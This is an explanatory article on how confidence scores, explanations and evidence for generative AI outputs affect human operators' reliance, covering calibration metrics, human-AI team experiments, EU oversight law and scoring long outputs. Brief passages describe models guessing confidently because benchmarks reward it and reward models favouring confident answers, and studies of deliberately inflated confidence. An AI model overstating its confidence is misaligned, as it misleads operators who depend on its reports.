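# Communicating uncertainty and explanations for generative AI outputs to human operators

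## What is communicated to the operator, and how collaboration is measured

Research on communicating uncertainty and explanations for generative AI outputs draws on machine learning, psychology and interface design. It studies how people can judge the text, computer code, images and other content these systems produce. The person judging an output, called the *operator*, may be a programmer reviewing generated code or a caseworker reading a drafted decision, and must decide which parts to accept, check or change. Mistakes can have serious consequences. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, give the example of a lawyer who in 2023 filed a court brief containing fake judicial opinions from ChatGPT.

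### How a language model writes, and why it can be wrong

A large language model generates text one *token* (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability the model assigned to the chosen token is that token's *generation probability*.

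A token's probability measures how expected the token was, not the chance that it is correct. After the words "The treaty was signed in", the token "March" may have a low probability because several other months are about equally likely, or because "Paris" would have fitted just as well. A popular misconception can have a high probability at every token. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that users want the chance that the output is factually right or meets their needs.

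Language models can write fluent text that is false because of how they are trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains, no statement in that text is labelled "true" or "false". Large models rarely get spelling or matching brackets wrong because these follow regular patterns, but a little-known person's birthday follows none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format. They also derive a rough minimum rate for such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthday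 facts wrong.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but the usual tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong scoring, that response earns nothing, while a guess sometimes earns a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Their examples date from May 2025 and do not show how often current models err, but the argument about incentives does not depend on error rates.

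### Confidence, explanation and evidence

Suppose an assistant advises halving a drug dose for a patient with kidney disease. The interface could add a *confidence cue*, such as "80% likely to be right". It could explain that the kidneys clear this drug, so the drug builds up when they work poorly. Or it could link to the passage in a prescribing guideline that recommends the lower dose.

A confidence cue, an explanation and a guideline passage support different decisions. The confidence cue helps the operator decide whether to check the output at all. The explanation gives the operator reasoning to inspect, although a plausible rationale may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The guideline passage gives the operator a basis for the advice that doesn't depend on the model, provided the passage supports that advice.

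Any of the three can be wrong while the others are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes work on "imperfect explanations", in which a correct prediction comes with an incorrect explanation or the reverse. An operator who rejects an answer because its explanation is bad may therefore be rejecting a correct answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

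Confidence scores can be judged on two distinct properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are well *calibrated* if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, and forecasters sometimes call it resolution.

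The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare average confidence with the share of right answers in each bin:

$$ECE = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|acc_b - conf_b\right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *B* is the number of bins, and *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*. For the answers in that bin, *acc_b* is the share that are right and *conf_b* is the average confidence. A perfect score is zero.

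The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p_i* in each answer and the outcome *o_i*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, but a low score is easy to get when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) therefore compares it with the score from always predicting *r*, the overall share of right answers. That baseline score is *r*(1 − *r*). The *Brier skill score* is the proportional improvement on the baseline, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

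The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of such bets won, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

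Three invented systems show how the measures differ. Each gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| System | Confidence shown | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 95% on the 70 right answers, 85% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| Informative | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

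The constant system is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, since every answer carries the same number. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse" and warn that it can make a method look excellent on ECE. With the inflated system, an operator who took the numbers at face value would accept most of the 30 wrong answers, each marked 85%, while one who had learned that 85% means "wrong" would catch them all. The inflated system's Brier score is still slightly worse than the constant system's because, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score combines calibration, resolution (how well the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones) and a part that depends only on how uncertain the outcomes are.

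Papers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones, matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) rates calibration as more useful for deployment. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) suggests the opposite, because poor calibration leads users to misread a score, but a score with zero discrimination gives them no information about which answers are correct. Discrimination seems more important for an operator with a long output and limited time. Poor calibration is also easier to fix. Developers can use a modest set of answers already marked right or wrong to rescale the scores without changing their order, for example with Platt scaling, a two-parameter method. Improving discrimination typically requires changes to the model's design or training, according to *Beyond Accuracy*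 (2025).

Operators need calibrated confidence figures when they have to set a threshold for accepting outputs. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests under which a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds *t*. The same arithmetic applies to accepting an output. If accepting an error does nine times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good, the operator should accept without checking only above 90%, and will make the wrong choice if outputs rated at 90% are right only 70% of the time.

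Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one suspected cause, that the reward models used in such training tend to favour confident responses.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects published AUROC values for discrimination on factual questions, most of which are between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71 and a quarter of answers wrong, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. The published values come from models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. The trade-off results from how well confidence ranks correct answers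 above wrong ones, and the loss of correct answers became negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95.

All these formulas assume that each confidence score applies to something that is either right or wrong, such as a multiple-choice answer. A four-page report is not simply right or wrong, so designers must first choose the *granularity* of the cue, meaning whether it refers to a token, a line, a claim or the whole output.

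### Reliance and complementarity

Good scores help only if people act on them well. *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting AI output that is right. Neither definition requires the AI to have influenced the person's decision. For example, if someone already believed a wrong answer and then saw the AI give the same one, accepting it counts as overreliance, even though they would have made the mistake anyway.

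Many experiments ask participants for a first answer, show them the AI's advice and then let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers focus on cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. If the person starts wrong and the AI is right, switching to the AI's answer is correct reliance and refusing to switch is underreliance. If the person starts right and the AI is wrong, switching is overreliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the two agree from the start.

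The procedure fits generative AI less well than it fits yes-or-no advice. People often ask for a draft or a program because they have not written one. Similarly, Kim and colleagues did not ask participants for a first answer because they did not expect participants to know the answers to the medical questions unaided. Acceptance of long outputs is also partial. An operator may fix one paragraph and overlook an error in the next, and so can show both good judgement and overreliance in the same document.

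*Complementarity* means that human and AI together do better than either alone. Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the AI answers 80, and the two together answer 76. The AI has helped the person, but accepting every AI answer would have been better. To score above 80, the person must correct more of the AI's 20 wrong answers than they spoil of its 80 right ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that uses a lower standard, requiring only that the pair beat the human alone. A pair with a strong AI can meet that standard even if the person adds nothing.

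### Outcomes that can move in opposite directions

Experiments in this field report many different outcomes, and an improvement in one does not imply an improvement in another.

*Agreement* is how often the operator's answer matches the AI's. Kim and colleagues use this measure but caution that participants may have reached the same answer on their own, so only differences between experimental groups are informative. Even then, lower agreement is an improvement only if people are rejecting wrong answers rather than correct ones.

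*Trust* is an attitude that researchers usually measure by questionnaire. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, and they may depend on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate.

*Accuracy* of the final decision is closer to what most organisations care about, but it depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people are answering yes-or-no questions, so rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, and a cue makes them reject 30 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers and 10 points more of its right ones. If the AI is right half the time, accuracy rises by 10 points. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same behaviour lowers accuracy by 8 points. Older experiments should be read with this in mind. Kim and colleagues, for example, made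 their fictional search engine wrong on half the questions to get enough right and wrong answers, and a current model may err far less often on the tasks people give it.

*Time* is also ambiguous, because a slower operator may be checking carefully or struggling with a cluttered screen. *Checking behaviour*, such as clicking on a source or running a test, is a measure of effort, but not of whether the operator checked the right things. A good cue might help operators catch more errors with less checking overall.

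What researchers measure can bias their conclusions. Thirteen of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance as such. A cue that made people suspicious of every output would look like a success if a study measured only overreliance.

### The legal requirement for human oversight

How well people oversee AI is also becoming a legal matter in the European Union, whose main AI law, the AI Act, sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including some in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. The article mentions interpretation tools but does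 not require a confidence score or any particular form of explanation.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the delay was partly because the technical standards were late.

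Enforcement may be difficult. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for placing the duty of awareness on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a screen displays a confidence score, but only an experiment with people can show whether the score helps overseers catch more errors.

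## Showing confidence when the output is a single answer

When the output is a single prediction or multiple-choice answer, one confidence score can cover all of it. Much of the research on this case used classifiers (models that pick one of a few fixed categories) rather than language models.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran two experiments in which people saw an AI's prediction when making decisions, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Showing a confidence score for each prediction helped people judge when to trust the AI, but did not by itself improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people also need knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. For example, knowing that a prediction is only 55% likely to be right is little use to someone who would otherwise be guessing.

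Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), studied teams in which the person and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. Even there, explanations did not reliably improve the results, according to Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*

### How people and AI do together on average

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments on human-AI combinations, mostly with non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies. Both meta-analyses report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

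| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| Combination compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people performed better on average with AI help, but the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 estimate for that second comparison, −0.35, rests on only 171 effect sizes because most experiments didn't measure the AI's performance alone. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step.

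Results varied widely around the averages. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the combination beat both partners when the person was stronger (+0.46) but fell well short of the AI when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Decision tasks showed losses, while content creation showed gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23. In the 2026 data, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though they caution that such comparisons between studies do not establish causes.

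These averages cover many kinds of AI help. Measuring the effect of a confidence score requires an experiment that shows the same AI answers with and without the score.

### What the score adds to the answer

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 272 people in *Beyond Predictions*. Participants saw a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and job, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, with feedback after each. The AI was right on 80% of the scored cases.

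| What participants saw | Average share right |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Information about each case helped more than a general statement about accuracy. The group that saw confidence scores also did slightly better than the AI alone, getting about 33 cases right compared with the AI's 32. Behzad and colleagues tested each group only against the people who had no AI, and the gains were statistically significant for confidence scores and for accuracy for similar people. They did not test the 3.5-point difference between seeing a prediction alone and seeing it with its confidence score, so that difference only suggests that adding the score helps.

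Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight wrong predictions had low confidence scores and four had misleadingly high ones. People who saw the scores were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors, but more likely to follow the high-confidence ones, than people who saw only the prediction. Showing confidence can thus cause overreliance on errors with high scores, so its net benefit depends on how many errors receive low scores.

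That ability is called discrimination. *Beyond Accuracy* examined its effect by pairing people with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC 0.1 higher was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points in the joint result's lead over the better of the person and the AI. Since the AIs were equally accurate, the gain came from confidence that better helped people decide which answers to accept.

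### When confidence points the wrong way

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how much damage misleading scores do. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first chose an answer on their own. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their choice.

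The scripted AI answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly (50%), while people working alone in a pilot study got about 26% right. On 8 puzzles, the confidence label fit the answer, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong. On 7 puzzles, the label was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. The other 5 answers were labeled medium confidence.

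When the confidence label matched, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When it was mismatched, the gain was 2 points, with a confidence interval (0 to 4) that included zero. Mismatched labels made people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one that the AI gave with high confidence, and much more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI offered the right one with low confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured this second error, underreliance, with an index on which values above 1 mean that people kept their wrong answer more often than they switched to the AI's right one. The index was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with mismatched ones.

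Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the AI's help 2.21 out of 4 when the labels matched and 2.09 when they did not. The confidence level affected ratings more, with 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single confident error does not violate it. Discrimination was perfect in the matching set, where every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong. The mismatched set reversed this pattern. Each participant saw both sets mixed together, so across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label matched the answer's correctness 8 times and contradicted it 7 times. The study therefore compares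 cases where the label happened to help with cases where it happened to mislead, not a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one.

The study also cannot show whether the labels were better than none, because every trial had one. Some of the 20-point gain presumably came from seeing the answers of an AI that was right about twice as often as the participants. The matched and mismatched labels were on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may have contributed too. The study does clearly show that people follow a confidence label even when it is nearly worthless overall.

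### Deliberately skewed scores

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to known limits in how people interpret probabilities.

This could happen, for example, if people give advice too little weight. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time ignores advice marked 80% but accepts advice marked 95%. Showing 95% on answers that are right 80% of the time would raise that person's accuracy on them from 60% to 80%. But if the inflation also led the person to accept answers that are right only half the time, it would lower their accuracy on those. The right amount of exaggeration depends on the person and the task, and exaggeration may stop working once people learn that the numbers are inflated.

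*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, by Cao and colleagues, in which confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. That is plausible if answers with higher scores were still more likely to be correct, and people learned how often answers with a given score were right.

### AI confidence changes people's own confidence

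An operator choosing between their own answer and the AI's has to compare their own confidence with the AI's. This comparison works less well if one level of confidence influences the other.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes in three stages of 40 cases each. Participants worked alone, then with an AI, then alone again, and gave their confidence in their own answer each time. In the middle stage, the AI was right on 80% of cases and its average confidence was also about 80%. Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and some of the shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift happened whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision as an equal or made the decision itself.

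Participants were right only about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not change between stages, so someone who picked up the AI's 80% confidence without its accuracy would have become overconfident. Telling people after each case whether they had been right reduced the shift in confidence, and their final confidence was then not significantly different from its starting level. Every participant saw the AI's confidence in the middle stage, so the experiment cannot show how confidence would have drifted with practice alone, although the change did appear when the AI was introduced.

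The result is a problem for systems that automatically follow whichever partner is more confident. If the operator's confidence drifts towards the AI's, it is a less reliable sign of when the operator is the better judge.

### What the operator knows and the AI does not

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score may lead to bad decisions when the operator has information the AI lacks. For example, a doctor may know a patient does not take the tablets listed in the record, or a caseworker may have heard an applicant explain a gap in employment. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a mathematical study of this problem by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez.

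Suppose an AI answers 300 yes-or-no cases and gives each answer a confidence score of 70%. It is right on 210 of them, so the score is calibrated. The operator has evidence that the AI lacks. In 200 cases, that evidence does not conflict with the AI's answer, and the AI is right 85% of the time. In the other 100, the evidence gives reason to doubt the answer, and the AI is right only 40% of the time.

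| | Cases | AI right | Right answers if the operator always follows the AI | Right answers if the operator overrules it in the doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grounds for doubt | 200 | 85% | 170 | 170 |
| Grounds for doubt | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 70% | 210 | 230 |

Overruling the AI in the doubtful cases gives 20 more right answers. But an operator who takes "70%" at face value will accept every answer, since 70% is better than even odds. The AI's accuracy is 70% across all 300 cases, but not in either of the two groups.

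Ignoring the score whenever in doubt is not a safe rule either. Suppose instead that the AI were right in 75% of the cases without grounds for doubt and in 60% of the doubtful ones. It would still be right in 210 cases overall, and the 70% score would still be calibrated, but overruling it in the doubtful cases would now reduce the number of right answers to 190. The operator sees the same screen in both situations, but should overrule the AI in doubtful cases only in the first.

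What Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez propose is a stricter standard, under which the score is calibrated separately for each level of the operator's own confidence. For answers marked *c*, ordinary calibration means:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score}=c) = c$$

The stricter version, a form of *multicalibration*, requires the same among the cases where the operator's own confidence is *h*, for every value of *h*:

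$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score}=c,\ \text{operator's confidence}=h) = c$$

In the example, the system would show 85% for the first group and 40% for the second. It would need a measure of the operator's confidence in each case, and developers would need past cases that recorded both the operator's confidence and the right answer. If the operator's confidence has drifted towards the AI's, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, those records become less informative.

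Sending each case to either the person or the AI does not avoid the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the software that assigns cases must identify where each is more accurate, and that it cannot fully do so when the person relies on information the software never receives.

### Errors and evidence in common

Private information helps because it lets the operator be right where the AI is wrong. More generally, a team can do better than both its members only if they make different mistakes.

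Suppose a person and an AI each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they miss the same 20, they agree on every question and neither can correct the other. If they miss no questions in common, they disagree on 40, and one of them is right each time. Someone who always picked the right answer in those disagreements would get all 100 right, while someone who tossed a coin would get about 80. The team's result therefore depends on how much the errors overlap and how well someone can pick the right answer when the two disagree.

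Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a simple test. Assume that the person answers first and that, when the AI agrees, the shared answer stands. The final result can then differ from the AI's only where the person overrules the AI, and from the person's first answer only where the person gives way:

- Final accuracy minus the AI's accuracy is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the AI, minus the share in which they wrongly overrule it.
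- Final accuracy minus the person's accuracy is the share of cases in which the person rightly gives way, minus the share in which they wrongly give way.

The team beats both members exactly when both differences are positive. Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to seven clinical studies and found that the team beat both members in three. The table shows one failure and one success. The rows of counts exclude cases where the clinician and the AI initially agreed.

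| | Knee MRI scans, 12 radiologists | Videos of colorectal lesions, 21 endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly overruled the AI | 202 | 954 |
| Wrongly overruled the AI | 238 | 251 |
| Rightly gave way | 46 | 827 |
| Wrongly gave way | 21 | 540 |
| Clinicians' accuracy at first | 76% | 77% |
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 73% |
| Final accuracy | 77% | 80% |

In all four studies where the team failed to beat both members, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In the three successes, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. This matches the 2024 meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts point mostly to underreliance. In all four failures, clinicians who started wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer more often than they switched. The radiologists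 switched in only 46 of 284 such cases. They rarely gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong.

Better discrimination could help here by showing when the AI is likely to be right in a disagreement. But Guo and colleagues argue that once the errors of the person and the AI overlap beyond a certain point, no rule for combining their answers and confidence scores can beat the better of the two. Their result does not cover discussions in which someone thinks of a new answer.

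An AI's forecasts are harder to use well when a person knows that they are informative but not how informative. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines this case. If the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, the person can use the AI in a way guaranteed to help. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee requires the AI to be better or the person to be worse, in proportion to the overlap. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction. They also prompted the model to take a contrarian view or look for what others had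 missed, but only one of 12 combinations of model instructions and tasks turned a positive correlation negative.

People and AI can also rely on the same evidence, which can make people overconfident even when both are right. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both suspect a tumour because of the same shadow on a scan. Their agreement adds little, but the radiologist may count the shadow twice and become much more certain. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when the overlap is large, a more capable AI can make a person who double-counts less accurate, because there is more shared evidence to count twice. Giving the AI too little weight partly offsets this mistake, so encouraging people to trust the AI more may backfire.

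Kong and colleagues fitted their model to data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone would have done better than people using it. They estimated that ideal trust would have added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Both AIs are old, and people would have even less to add to a stronger one on the same kind of questions.

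### A contest in which teams did better

Teams of people and AI outperformed their members in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. The tournament had 23 experienced human players and 16 AI agents. On the questions where people and AI worked together, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

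| | Share right |
|---|---|
| Human players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better of the two AI teammates on each question | 77.6% |
| Final team answer | 81.7% |

The final figure is higher than what a team would get by always choosing its better AI teammate. It also slightly exceeds the 81.2% of questions on which at least one human or AI answer was initially right, because discussion sometimes produced a right answer that nobody had given. The limits that Guo and colleagues derived do not cover such answers.

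The confidence scores contributed little to the teams' success. When the people and the AIs disagreed, choosing by the AIs' stated confidence was hardly better than chance. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed just 2.2% of the teams' revised answers to confidence scores, and those were right 52.3% of the time. Teams relied far more on whether the two AIs agreed (54.8%) and on their own knowledge (35.0%). With practice, they also got better at picking the right AI when the two disagreed, from 27% of the time early on to 75% by the end.

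The setting favoured teamwork between people and AI. The question writers tried to choose questions that people and AI would find difficult in different ways, so their errors overlapped less than they might elsewhere. Trivia answers are often easier to recognise than to recall, which lets players check a suggestion against what they know. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their accuracy does not represent that of current systems.

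### Should people answer before they see the AI's answer?

People answered before they saw the AI's answer in the tournament, the seven clinical studies, and the experiments by Fregosi and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Behzad and colleagues showed the AI's prediction together with the case. None of these studies varied only the order, so they cannot show which order is better.

The main argument for having operators answer first is that they must consult their own evidence before the AI's answer can influence them. Answering first also gives the system a record of the operator's confidence, which the stricter form of calibration requires. A disagreement between the two separately formed answers is a useful warning that one of them is wrong.

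The main argument against having operators answer before they see the AI's answer is that people become attached to their first answer. In the tournament, when a team's wrong first answer matched one AI teammate's and the other AI was right, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. The clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies also held on to wrong first answers. But without a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, we can't tell how much of this came from having already answered. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, which could happen whether people answer before or after seeing the prediction.

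Answering before seeing the AI's output does not fully protect people's judgement. In the study by Li and colleagues, participants gave their own answer and confidence on every case before seeing the AI's, but their confidence still drifted towards the AI's over successive cases.

Whether operators record their own answer before or after seeing the AI's probably matters most when they have evidence of their own. A doctor who has examined the patient has a judgment to record before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Asking an operator without such evidence to guess first takes time, and they may then defend a wrong guess.

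## Why one confidence score does not fit a long output

A calibrated score of 80% on a multiple-choice answer means there is an 80% chance that the answer is correct. On a four-page report, the same score could mean an 80% chance that the report contains no errors, or it could mean that about 80% of the statements are true, in which case the report certainly contains errors.

### Mostly right, or wrong by one character

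Researchers usually split a long text into *atomic claims*, single statements that someone can check separately. "Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician born in 1815" contains three. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) defines *factual precision* as the share of a text's claims that the evidence supports, so a text with 27 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of 90%.

Because a long output can be partly correct, *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the single probability of correctness with a probability for each quality level, such as scores from 0 to 5. A model might give a 10% chance to a score of 5, 60% to a 4 and 30% to anything lower. The operator can then see how good the text probably is, but not where its faults are. *DECK* (2026) gives the example of a biography that repeats a common misconception and also contains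 invented details about obscure dates. The model may repeat the misconception confidently every time but invent different dates on each attempt, and one score for the whole biography would not separate these two kinds of error.

Code that is mostly correct may still be useless. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a generated function that gives wrong results because it has "1" where it needs "-1", even though nearly every character is correct.

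### Combining the scores of many claims

Suppose a report has 30 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formulas for *n* items that are each right with probability *p*:

$$P(\text{all right}) = p^n \qquad\qquad E[\text{errors}] = n(1-p)$$

Suppose a report makes 30 claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole report is right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. But if all 30 claims depend on one assumption, such as that a medical file belongs to the right patient, so that they are either all true or all false, that chance is 95%. The expected number of errors is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 in both cases.

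| | Independent errors | Claims stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 21% | 95% |
| One error | 34% | 0% |
| Two errors | 26% | 0% |
| Three or more errors | 19% | 5% (all 30 wrong) |
| Expected errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the claims are either all correct or all wrong, checking one settles the rest. If errors are independent, an operator who has confirmed 29 claims has learned nothing about the last one.

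The chance of a faultless report could even be zero. If half of all such reports contained exactly one error and the other half exactly two, each claim could still be 95% likely to be true. With *p* fixed, clustering errors raises the chance of a faultless report, because the same number of errors falls in fewer reports. *Toward Epistemic Stability* suggests that clustering can also push the chance below *pⁿ*, because one wrong assumption sets off a cascade, but a cascade does this by adding errors, which lowers *p* itself.

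A designer who wants a single number could use the average, the lowest or the product of the claim scores. Three invented reports show how these methods differ.

| Report | Average | Minimum | Product | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30 claims at 95% | 95% | 95% | 21% | 1.5 |
| B: 29 claims at 98%, one at 8% | 95% | 8% | 4% | 1.5 |
| C: 300 claims at 99% | 99% | 99% | 5% | 3 |

The average is the expected share of true claims, whether or not errors are correlated. But it is the same for A and B, even though one claim in B is almost certainly wrong. If errors are independent, correcting that claim raises B's chance of having no errors from 4% to 56%, while correcting one claim in A raises A's chance only from 21% to 23%.

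The minimum does reveal B's bad claim. It is also an upper limit on the probability that the whole text has no errors, because that requires even the weakest claim to be true. But an operator who compared reports by their minimum would rate C the safest, even though it has the most expected errors.

The product estimates the chance that nothing is wrong, which is what matters when one error spoils the whole output. It is nearly the same for B and C, though only B has an obvious place to look for an error. It also shrinks with length, so very long texts score close to zero even when almost all their claims are true. When errors tend to occur together, the real chance of no errors lies between the product and the minimum.

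None of these numbers reflects how much harm an error would do. A wrong dose counts the same as a wrong middle initial.

### How far errors come together in practice

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and used an automated checker to mark each claim as supported or not. Errors in neighbouring claims had a correlation of about 0.1, and errors further apart had almost none. A correlation of 0.1 matters more when errors are rare. If one claim in ten is wrong, the chance of an error is 19% right after a wrong claim and 9% right after a correct one.

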